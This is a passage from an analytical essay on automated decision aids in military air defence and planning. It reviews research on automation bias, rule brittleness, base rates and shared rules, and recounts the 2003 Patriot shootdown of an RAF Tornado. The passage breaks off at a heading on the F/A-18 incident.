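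The task in DASH 2 was to plan how a given set of aircraft and weapons should strike a given set of targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the software's plans would have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the general's caution with an enthusiastic Air Force press release from a few days earlier.

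In DASH 3, 97 percent of the best machine system's plans were viable, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. For human planners in general, the figure was 48 percent. Comparing the best machine with typical people exaggerates the difference, though a fairer comparison probably wouldn't eliminate a gap of this size. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution", according to War on the Rocks.

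Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said his team had seen no hallucinations (outputs the software had made up). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software had made subtle errors. A subtle error, such as a tanker arriving ten minutes late, is harder for a reviewer to find than an invented airfield, but it can still make a plan fail.

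In DASH 2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, according to the Department of War. But officials have publicised results only on speed, quantity and viability. Collins (2026) writes in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the tools can lighten battle managers' cognitive load, but gives no measurement to support this.

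Collins gives a figure that points to a possible new burden. In one hour, two vendors' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of the ten best solutions to every problem would need 67 minutes. Because the systems rank their solutions, the officer could look at only the first two or three, but then the ranking would largely determine the choice, and a ranking error could leave the best plan unread in position 40. Faster planning helps a commander who has too few options but does little for one who lacks the time to judge them.

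### Whether operators catch wrong advice

Mary Cummings warned in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people who receive a computer's answer may stop looking for evidence against it. Time pressure, the usual reason for giving them the computer, makes this more likely.

Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, studied the problem with a simulated command task. The 100 participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous of three enemy units on a map and the friendly artillery unit that should engage it. They could follow the computer's advice, ignore it, or press a button to see the distances the advice was based on.

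Participants chose correctly about 83 percent of the time when working alone, 94 percent when the advice was always right, and 89 percent when it was right four times out of five. In the last condition, they were slower and less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

An average can rise even as performance on the dangerous cases gets worse, so the average of 89 percent does not by itself show that imperfect advice is a clear improvement. For example, suppose people with an 80 percent reliable aid are right in 95 percent of cases when its advice is good and in 60 percent when it is bad. They will be right 88 percent of the time overall, compared with 83 percent without the aid, but they will do much worse than they would have alone in the cases where the aid is wrong. If those cases include most of the friendly aircraft, the aid makes the defence more dangerous to its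 own side.

The participants did the task alone first, then with perfect advice and finally with imperfect advice. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from practice, and the 50 trials with perfect advice may have encouraged them to trust the advice too much. Parasuraman and colleagues mainly wanted to compare two groups with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. One group checked the advice more often and was more accurate when the advice was wrong. Studies of single genes and behaviour have often failed to replicate, so the genetic result needs caution. The association between checking and accuracy is more useful for designing a system, although it doesn't prove that making people check more would improve their accuracy.

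Drawing on earlier research, Parasuraman and colleagues also write that neither expertise nor instructions to be accountable reduce automation bias. If so, a command can't solve the problem by using experienced officers or by reminding them that they are responsible for the result.

Gegoff and colleagues found a milder effect. Students who saw the computer's scores also had to say whether those scores were accurate. They were right 94 percent of the time without recommendations and 93 percent with them, a tiny but statistically significant difference. The students worked in more favourable conditions than most operators do, since they had up to a minute for each mission, got feedback after every answer and knew that they would have to judge the information.

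Errors are also far more common in experiments than they should be in a working military system. When one recommendation in five is wrong, people soon learn that checking is worthwhile. But an operator who reviews 48 routine decisions an hour, with an error rate of one in a thousand, will see an error about once every 21 hours and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

When errors are rare, most of even a good reviewer's objections can be wrong. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 plans, of which 970 are workable, the rate claimed for the best system in DASH 3. The reviewer catches 24 of the 30 bad plans but also rejects 97 of the workable ones, so about four out of five objections are wrong. Colleagues will start to doubt the reviewer, who may respond by objecting less often and miss more bad plans.

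### More automation, worse failures?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions, and their workload tended to fall, though less consistently. But they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information.

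On the invented warship, that boundary lies between combining the evidence and recommending engagement. The findings therefore support an aid that organises the facts and leaves the choice to the operator. In contrast, the results of Gegoff and colleagues support giving a recommendation, because their students chose better with one than without, even with the same supporting information. Their test included many wrong recommendations, but no one had to take over after the system failed completely, which is when a person who has lost track of events may do worst.

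Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off applies to trained crews. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find it among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the study had not properly tested their prediction. Professional operators have years of practice, work in teams and know their plant well, so they may keep track of events when a student in a laboratory would not. Giving a missile crew more automation on the assumption that the crew is immune to the trade-off would be a worse mistake than assuming that the trade-off is universal.

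### Checking by solving the problem again

The surest protection against automation bias is to reach an answer independently and then compare it with the machine's. In *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989) saw eight Air Force targeting specialists with 2 to 12 years' experience do this without being asked. The specialists received a list of enemy air bases to attack over three days, ranked by an expert system simulated on paper, and had to explain why the system had ranked the top three so highly.

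The specialists typically worked through the problem with their own criteria, compared their answer with the system's, and only then looked for the reasons for any difference. A specialist might say, for example, that he didn't understand why the system recommended attacking one base when he would have picked another. This is a sensible way to check advice, but it requires the operator to do the whole job by hand and then make the comparison as well. In the formula at the start of this section, $c$ is then larger than $t$, and the system adds to the operator's work.

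Four of the specialists also received a one-page summary of the steps the system followed. They correctly judged 65 percent of the factors behind its rankings, compared with 56 percent for the other four. The group was too small for this difference to be reliable, but it agrees with a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk, in which people worked better with an expert system if they had an accurate idea of how it reasoned. People who had that understanding did better when their own method differed from the system's than when it was the same. This makes sense because a second opinion reached by the same method is likely to repeat the same mistake.

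Tolcott and colleagues discovered a fault in their simulated system only after they had scored the answers. When a base had only one or two aircraft outside its shelters, the system gave those aircraft a high priority, which the researchers admitted was the opposite of any reasonable answer. The specialists' rankings of targets at each base agreed with the system's in 60 percent of the comparisons that did not involve unsheltered aircraft, but in only 44 percent of those that did. Some of the answers marked as errors were probably better than the official ones. Someone who had only read an explanation of the system's steps might have learned to reproduce the fault.

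Disagreement does not show whether the system or the user is right, though. The system considered how an attack would reduce enemy flights over the next few days, and some specialists wanted to hit exposed aircraft immediately because they overlooked or rejected this delayed effect. The researchers recommended a display that would show the user's preferred target next to the system's and compare the factors behind each, with more detail on request. This would help users find the source of a disagreement faster. They would still have to pick a target first, so the display would speed up the comparison but not the independent judgement that makes the comparison valuable.

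A crew can re-solve a sample of the routine cases, though not all of them. If an operator re-solves 6 of the 48 automated decisions each hour at 20 seconds each, the work takes two minutes and leaves 14 of the 16 minutes that automation saves. Choosing the six with the worst consequences would protect more lives per minute than choosing at random, but would reveal less about the cases the system classifies as harmless. With either method, the operator has to record an answer before seeing the system's, or the check may become another way of approving the system's answer.

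### Vigilance and loss of skill

Watching for rare mistakes is tiring even when there is little to do. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of them within half an hour. An operator monitoring an accurate expert system has a similar task, but a wrong recommendation may look exactly like a right one.

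Patriot personnel told Chinnis and colleagues in the 1980s that operators became bored in the fully automatic mode and lacked confidence in it. Distrust may not be enough to keep operators alert when they have nothing to do for hours, even though someone who distrusts a machine ought to watch it closely. A low workload score from such a crew would be accurate, but it would also be a reason to worry that the crew was not alert.

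Operators also lose practice at the decisions the system makes for them. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that were normally automated, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The study is small and concerns pilots, but it suggests that judgement may need more practice than physical control.

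The same risk applies to planning staff. War on the Rocks warns that officers who stop practising planning without software may be unable to do it when the network fails or the data are bad. In an air-defence crew, the loss of skill would be hardest to notice in routine cases. A new operator who has never sorted tracks by hand may not learn what is normal well enough to notice an odd track. In that case, automating easy decisions would save time but remove the practice operators need for hard ones.

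Regular manual sessions could preserve these skills. An operator who identifies tracks by hand for one hour in every eight gives up an eighth of the system's saving. That seems reasonable, but testing crews after several months on this schedule would be necessary to find out whether one hour in eight is the right amount.

### Where the freed attention goes

The 1985 experiment is still the best evidence that an expert system can direct attention to difficult cases. Those cases were difficult for the computer because its cues conflicted. They were not complex in Rasmussen's sense, since a participant could settle them by applying one learned rule, which was to trust the side of the screen. Choosing the nearest artillery unit or weighing a vehicle's fuel against its travel time also follows a procedure. None of these tasks required people to reason about an enemy's purpose or to deal with a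 situation that no procedure covered.

A well-designed system should therefore get people to look at the cases it refers, and even to handle them better under a heavy load. But the time it saves has not been shown to improve knowledge-based decisions. Treating the injured patients in the TraumaFlow trial was closer to that kind of problem, and there the aid helped by reminding doctors of routine steps, while their workload stayed about the same. Such reminders may be a more realistic aim for rules. An officer trying to work out why an aircraft has turned towards the ship may benefit more from a reminder that nobody has checked the list of returning flights than from another 48 seconds to think.

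A command may also use the time saved to cut staff. War on the Rocks argues that AI should allow smaller headquarters, with most of the cuts among people who produce information and few among those with the experience to challenge it. In the example of the 60 decisions, an operator who checks each automated decision for 8 seconds still has 10.4 minutes of decision work an hour. If the command then halves the crew, each remaining operator has 96 automated decisions to check and 24 complex ones to make. That takes 20.8 minutes an hour, slightly more than before the system arrived, with no extra time for any of the complex decisions.

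## Why fixed rules fail when circumstances change

An expert system applies its rules the same way to the first and last tracks of a watch. Neither fatigue nor a near miss the day before affects it. This consistency is the best argument for using rules to make decisions, and decades of evidence support it.

### The case for consistency

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians who weighed the facts of each case with simple formulas that used those facts to predict outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. He found about 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinician. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in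 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and people were clearly better in only 6 to 16 percent.

Formulas might win only because researchers fit them to known outcomes, an advantage that Lewis Goldberg removed in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from a personality test whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula to that psychologist's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas that imitated them. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.)

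That gain is small, but Robyn Dawes described a larger one in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). People's predictions of graduate students' grades had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while models of those people's judgments reached 0.50. A formula that weighted every fact equally reached 0.60. Random weights did about as well as the models, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. An expert's most valuable contribution may therefore be to choose the facts, because a crude rule can combine them well enough.

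A little algebra shows how an imitation can beat the original. Let $R$ be the correlation between a judge's ratings and the model of that judge. The judge's correlation with the truth is then

$$r_{\text{judge}} = R\,r_{\text{model}} + u\sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

where $r_{\text{model}}$ is the model's correlation with the truth, and $u$ is the correlation between the truth and whatever the model leaves out of the judge's ratings. If the model leaves out only mood, fatigue and carelessness, $u$ is zero and the judge does worse than the model. In the study of grades, an $R$ of 0.66 would be enough to explain the whole drop from 0.50 to 0.33.

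In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) extended the argument to organisations. They define noise as unwanted variation among judgements that ought to agree. At one insurance company, underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives typically expect two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent. Noise matters even if the errors cancel out on average, because a customer who pays too much gets no benefit from another who pays too little. Likewise, if a crew fires at a friendly aircraft and ignores a hostile one, the second error does not make up for the first.

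Military judgement also varies from person to person. The five officers who hunted the same simulated submarine each started between one and five of the modelled tasks. In the air-defence experiment of Chinnis and colleagues, the best participant gave the best response to 91 percent of the tied aircraft and the worst participant did so for 56 percent, though both had the same information and training. A rule would have removed that spread and let the designers find and correct a mistake once for everyone, which they could not do with the separate habits of 24 people.

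### The broken leg

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows the professor has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. The formula would leave out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the professor's record.

In the equation above, this kind of knowledge makes $u$ greater than zero. If the model's correlation with the truth is 0.50 and $R$ is 0.8, $u$ only has to exceed about 0.17 for the judge to outperform the model. The evidence for formulas therefore implies that in most of the studies people had too little extra knowledge to make up for their inconsistency, not that such knowledge is worthless. Grove and Meehl suggested in 1996 that the clinicians' rare wins came partly from chance and partly from having more information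 than the formula.

People tend to find too many reasons to overrule a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, describe a study of brain disease in which a formula classified 83 percent of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians classified 58 percent correctly without the formula and 75 percent when they could see its answer. They would have reached 83 percent by never overruling it.

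Evidence from business forecasting is more favourable to human adjustment. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust computer-generated figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners who make large changes probably know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, but they may make small ones with little reason.

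Experiments with newer systems have had similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Working together tended to improve on that better performance when the person was the stronger of the two, and to fall short of it when the AI was.

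The 1985 air-defence experiment comes close to a military test of the broken-leg problem, because its computer ignored the most reliable cue, the side of the screen. The published figures imply that participants judged 56 to 63 percent of the tied aircraft correctly, depending on the arrangement and the load, compared with 50 percent for the computer alone and 76 percent for a program that used the side of the screen. Participants therefore did better than the computer, but adding the cue to its rule would have improved accuracy more. Across all aircraft, including ties, the cue raised the best achievable accuracy from 65 to 77 percent.

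The side of the screen was a weaker clue than a broken leg, which anyone can verify and which almost settles the prediction. An operator has evidence as strong as Meehl's broken leg if he has just heard by radio that a helicopter with a dead transponder is returning to the ship. A mere feeling that a track looks wrong may be right, but the studies of overrides give little reason to expect it to be.

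### Brittleness and the kinds of change

Consider a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. If someone breaks a leg, one prediction is wrong, but if the cinema closes, the formula is wrong every night until someone rewrites it. Most of the studies that favour formulas tested them on cases much like those they were built for, so they provide little evidence of how a formula performs after a change like this.

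A rule-based system is brittle when it fails sharply, often without warning, on cases its rules were not written for. The engineering paper *A Second Generation Expert System for Diagnosis and Repair* notes that expert systems often agree with human specialists, but their performance does not decline gradually at the limits of their knowledge. A specialist in that position usually slows down, asks questions or admits to being unsure, while a rule whose conditions are met still produces its usual conclusion and certainty factor.

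Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, list several causes of brittleness. Designers may fail to anticipate a situation, knowingly simplify the task to save money or time, misjudge how their system will behave, or make a programming mistake. More interviews with experts would help only with the situations that nobody anticipated.

Circumstances can change in several ways, and a system can detect only some of them from its own inputs.

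| What changes | Example on a warship | What the system could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The radar reads every height 10 percent too low | Impossible or contradictory readings, but not a plausible error in every track |
| Base rates | Attacks become rare and friendly traffic grows | A change in how many tracks raise an alarm, but not which of them are hostile |
| Enemy behaviour | Slow drones replace fast jets | Values unlike any on record, but not familiar values with a new meaning |
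| Goals or rules of engagement | A ceasefire begins | Nothing, unless someone enters the change |
| The opponent's knowledge | Attackers stay just outside the thresholds | Perhaps a cluster of tracks near a threshold |

A fault is easiest to detect when it produces impossible readings, such as an aircraft climbing 10,000 feet in a second. A 10 percent error in height still gives every track a plausible height, so the system would need a second source to detect it, such as the heights that airliners report through their transponders. An improvement to the equipment can cause as much trouble as a fault. If a more sensitive radar starts to show flocks of birds, which never answer IFF, a rule about missing replies will apply to them even though its author never saw birds on a screen. The number of tracks would rise suddenly, so the system could at least alert the crew that something had changed.

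A system can detect a change in enemy behaviour if the change produces unusual measurements. For example, a drone flying at 80 knots stands out in records that contain only jets. But if an enemy starts launching missiles from ordinary cargo aircraft, the measurements will look the same as before, even though an aircraft that matches them may now be a threat. The system could learn of this change only from outcomes, the first of which might be a missile attack.

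Sensors can't detect a change in orders, so a rule-based system can keep making recommendations that no longer fit them. A fast track closing on the ship may justify a missile the day before a ceasefire but only a warning the day after. The track's speed, height and IFF response are the same, and the system may identify the aircraft just as accurately, but its recommendation is wrong because the command now wants a different response. People can miss a change of orders too, but a crew that has heard about the ceasefire can work out many of its consequences without a list, whereas someone has to identify and edit each affected rule in the system.

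### When hostile aircraft become rare

A change in the base rate can make a rule's alarms unreliable even when the rule's error rates stay the same. Suppose a rule flags 95 percent of hostile aircraft and 2 percent of friendly ones, where "friendly" means any aircraft that is not hostile. The table shows the results for 1,000 aircraft.

| Hostile aircraft | Hostile aircraft flagged | Friendly aircraft flagged | Alarms that are right |
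|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9% |

A rule that catches 95 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags one friendly aircraft in 50 will be right in about 98 percent of its alarms when half the aircraft are hostile. If only one in 500 is hostile, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false. To get back to 98 percent, the rule would have to flag only one friendly aircraft in 25,000 while still catching 95 percent of the hostile ones, and few rules based on speed, height and silence could come close to that.

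Anyone who tested the rule during the heavy fighting would have seen 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, and would have had good reason to trust it. A crew that joined later, in the quiet period, would see about ten false alarms for every correct one and reasonably distrust the same rule. Both judgments would be right for the conditions each group saw. The danger is that crews will keep trusting the rule, or leave the system set to fire without approval, after the conditions that justified doing so have changed.

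A system could detect part of this change by counting its own alarms. They would fall from 48.5 percent of all tracks to 2.2 percent, and the base rate follows from the share of tracks flagged, $f$:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{f - 0.02}{0.93}$$

The calculation works well for large changes, but it cannot distinguish a very low base rate from zero. Among 1,000 tracks, the rule would flag about 22 if two aircraft were hostile and 20 if none were, a difference that chance variation would hide. The calculation also depends on the false-alarm rate staying at 2 percent. If bad weather doubled that rate while no hostile aircraft were flying, the formula would wrongly indicate that about one aircraft in 50 was hostile.

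Human crews cannot be relied on to catch this error. In a study published in 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave 60 doctors and students at Harvard teaching hospitals a similar problem, about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives 5 percent of healthy people a positive result. A person who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of having the disease, but only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer was 95 percent. A crew can still do better than the rule because it usually knows whether there is a war.

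A real base rate can be far from the one planners expected, as figures in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* show. US forces took Patriot batteries to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, and prepared to run them with considerable autonomy. According to a Defense Science Board task force, the first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the invented rule had been applied to that mixture, about 1 percent of its alarms would have been correct. This is only a rough guide, because an attack may involve more than one missile and no battery saw every sortie, but no plausible correction would bring the figure close to 98 percent.

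### An opponent who has learned the rules

An enemy, unlike the weather, can study a ship's rules and adapt to them. The invented rule in the section on expert judgement ranks a silent aircraft as a possible threat if it comes from the coast at more than 300 knots and below 5,000 feet. An attacker who knows this can approach at 290 knots. The attacker could learn the threshold from captured software, but might also find it with a few harmless flights. Suppose the attacker knows only that the height limit lies between zero and 10,000 feet, and can tell from the ship's radio warnings whether each flight has triggered the rule. Because the rule is perfectly consistent, each flight can reliably halve the remaining range, and seven flights locate the limit to within 80 feet.

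The variation that Kahneman and his co-authors want to remove offers some protection here. Suppose ten officers use different speed thresholds, spread evenly from 255 to 345 knots and averaging 300. Four would react to the aircraft at 290 knots, whereas ten crews using the rule would all ignore it. The attacker would also need many more test flights, because the response to each would depend on who was on watch.

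The same spread of thresholds also means that four of the ten officers would ignore an aircraft at 310 knots, which the rule would catch every time. Inconsistency reduces accuracy when cases arrive by chance, as they mostly do in medicine or insurance, but it can be useful when an opponent chooses the cases to defeat the decision-maker. The most important reason for caution in applying the studies by Meehl and his successors to air defence is that they did not involve an enemy who was trying to be misclassified.

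Track data may reveal that an opponent has learned the rules. If attackers consistently fly at 290 knots, a system that records speeds could show tracks clustering just below the threshold. But this pattern becomes clear only after many tracks, and a commander planning one decisive attack has no reason to produce that many.

### Ten crews with one rule

Crews that follow the same rule also make the same mistakes. If ten crews each judge the same 1,000 cases and get 10 percent wrong, they make 1,000 errors in total, whether they judge independently or all follow one rule with that error rate. But when they follow the rule, all ten crews are wrong on the same 100 cases, while independent errors are spread over many more cases.

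| Cases out of 1,000 | Ten independent crews | Ten crews with one rule |
|---|---|---|
| No crew is wrong | 349 | 900 |
| At least one crew is wrong | 651 | 100 |
| At least five crews are wrong | Fewer than 2 | 100 |
| All ten crews are wrong | Practically none | 100 |

Which pattern is better depends on how many crews must err for a disaster to happen. If ten ships are watching for a missile and any of them could shoot it down, independent crews are far safer because all ten would have to miss it. Crews with a shared rule would all miss it in 10 percent of cases. If an airliner passes all ten ships, one mistaken crew is enough to destroy it. Independent crews would put it in danger in 65 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for crews with a shared rule.

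So common rules protect better against firing at the wrong aircraft than against failing to notice an attack. This is true only while the error rate stays at 10 percent. If the rules have a gap that covers a particular airliner route, all ten ships will make the same mistake every time an airliner flies it, and an enemy who finds a gap in the rules for detecting missiles can exploit it with every missile.

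Second opinions are also less useful when ships share a rule. If a captain asks a neighbouring ship to confirm an identification, a crew that judges independently will repeat a mistake one time in ten, but a crew that applies the same rule to the same facts will always repeat it.

Real crews are somewhere between these extremes, since they share training, doctrine and often the same radar picture. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that AI is pushing armed forces towards the uniform end. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to describe how common AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that lets people recognise novelty and deception. Their argument rests on Clausewitz's theory of command and concerns modern AI in general, but the same arithmetic applies to a set of IF-THEN rules.

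### Pilots with a planner that trusted the forecast

The usual safeguard against brittleness is to have a person make the final decision. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how well this works when a computer's recommendation is poor, in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather.

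Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Ten others could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as each case began, and these pilots could also use all the other tools. Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order.

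In the second case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route and the wind favoured going north around it. Four of the ten pilots who had only the sketching tool went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was beyond what the program could handle well. Storms covered a wide area, and the program treated the forecast as certain. With the strictest limits, no turbulence and no rain, it recommended an eastern route between two severe storms that might merge. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it recommended a more sensible route to the west. The strictest limits, which were the default for automatic suggestions, therefore produced the more dangerous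 route.

One of the ten pilots with only the sketching tool chose the eastern route, compared with three of those who could ask the computer for routes and four of those who received one automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the study, Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is accurate but sounds like stronger evidence than it is, because with ten pilots in each group, a difference between one and four could easily arise by chance (an exact test gives $p \approx 0.3$).

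The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative than the count. Nine of the ten who received automatic suggestions explored more than one general direction in detail instead of simply accepting the computer's route, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out a western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third. They then returned by default to the computer's route, without asking how uncertain the forecast was around that route. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

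The pilots checked, but they held the alternative to a stricter standard than the suggestion, so automation bias in the simple sense of not checking doesn't describe this well. An operator who sees "engage" on the screen before examining a track could likewise find one flaw in the innocent explanation and then treat the computer's as proved. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' flying experience and their performance.

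The pilots without computer suggestions also had problems. The one who chose the eastern route picked the best next waypoint each time and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another flew east around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. Over the two cases, suggestions seem to have kept several pilots from wasting eight minutes but led a few others to fly between thunderstorms. A count of good and bad choices would therefore favour the computer, even though its suggestions did not reduce the number of dangerous ones.

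Smith, McCoy and Layton's 1997 paper covers the use of the same planning tool by 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. It concludes that an early recommendation can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions, so a bad one can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. The timing matters because a person who has already accepted the computer's weather assessment has less to check its recommendation against.

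### Technicians as the program's hands

David Woods described a related problem in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He thought that in the typical expert system of the time, the program controlled the questions, and the user fetched data for it and then accepted or rejected its answer. The user was responsible for the outcome but had little part in the reasoning. Woods feared that people in this position would either reject all of the program's answers or stop overruling it, because the consequences of a mistaken override could be too serious for them. He also pointed out that very little was known about how well people can tell a program's good answers from its bad ones.

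Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians using an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program's designers had assumed that users would follow its instructions step by step, but the work often deviated from this plan because some instructions were not specific enough, some conditions were unusual, people made slips, and some faults were beyond the program's competence. To recover, technicians needed to know the equipment well and take an active part in the diagnosis, which did not fit the passive role of data gatherer that the system gave them.

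A small departure from procedure can make a rule-based program fail in routine use, even without a new enemy or a new sensor. If a technician measures at the wrong point, the program receives a false reading and may base every later question on it. It can then identify the wrong fault even though all its rules are correct, and it cannot detect the error unless its designers anticipated that particular mistake.

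Thirty years later, researchers were still discussing how to deal with such systems. Rayo, Smith and colleagues (2017) brought together specialists in *Making Brittle Technologies Useful*, including Emilie Roth from the technicians' study and Philip Smith from the flight-planning experiments. An air-defence crew facing the technicians' problem would have far less time to repeat a measurement.

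## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire at a track that their computer had classified as a missile. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado returning to base. On 2 April, a Patriot interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two operators watch the tracks. A battalion command centre directs several batteries. The Army had bought Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but by 2003 it used the system mainly against ballistic missiles.

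### The Tornado

The fullest public official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet.

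Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. Written as a rule, the criterion was roughly: IF a track flies as an anti-radiation missile might AND it does not answer IFF, THEN classify it as an anti-radiation missile. The programmed limits were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fell within them. The Board thought the limits should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal (2004) that many coalition aircraft could have fallen within them.

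In an MIT thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) infers that the limits were broad because the Army stations Patriot all over the world and needs it to recognise many countries' missiles. That is a sensible reason for broad limits, provided that someone narrows them when a battery arrives at a specific location.

The lack of an IFF reply was already one of the conditions for the missile classification, so the unanswered query was not the separate confirmation it appeared to be. A single dead transponder therefore helped produce the missile symbol on the screen and also removed the most obvious reason to doubt it.

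The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault. Ground staff had tested the encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have been apparent in the cockpit. The crew thought their IFF was working, so they had no reason to use the coalition's procedure for returning without it.

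The Board named several other contributory factors. The table gives its view of how the main ones affected the outcome.

| Factor | The Board's view |
|---|---|
| Tornado's Mode 4 fault | A reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch |
| Broad missile criteria | The Tornado met them as it began its descent |
| Training to fire early | With a delay, the system would probably have reclassified the track as its path changed |
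| Battery's missing communications equipment | A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft |
| No codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF | This made the accident more likely |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Flight routes | Planners who allowed for the batteries' positions might have chosen a different route |

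Some of these factors were related. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This limited their view of the airspace, and the Board thought it might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to get. McCarthy more definitely attributes the absence of the codes to the missing data link. Without the codes, the battery relied on Mode 4 alone to identify friendly aircraft. Even with them, it might have received no reply if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

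Waiting was right if the track was an aircraft but could be fatal if it was a missile. The crew had been watching up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, and their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. Their training had focused on generic threats and given little attention to false alarms or threats specific to Iraq.

### The F/A-18

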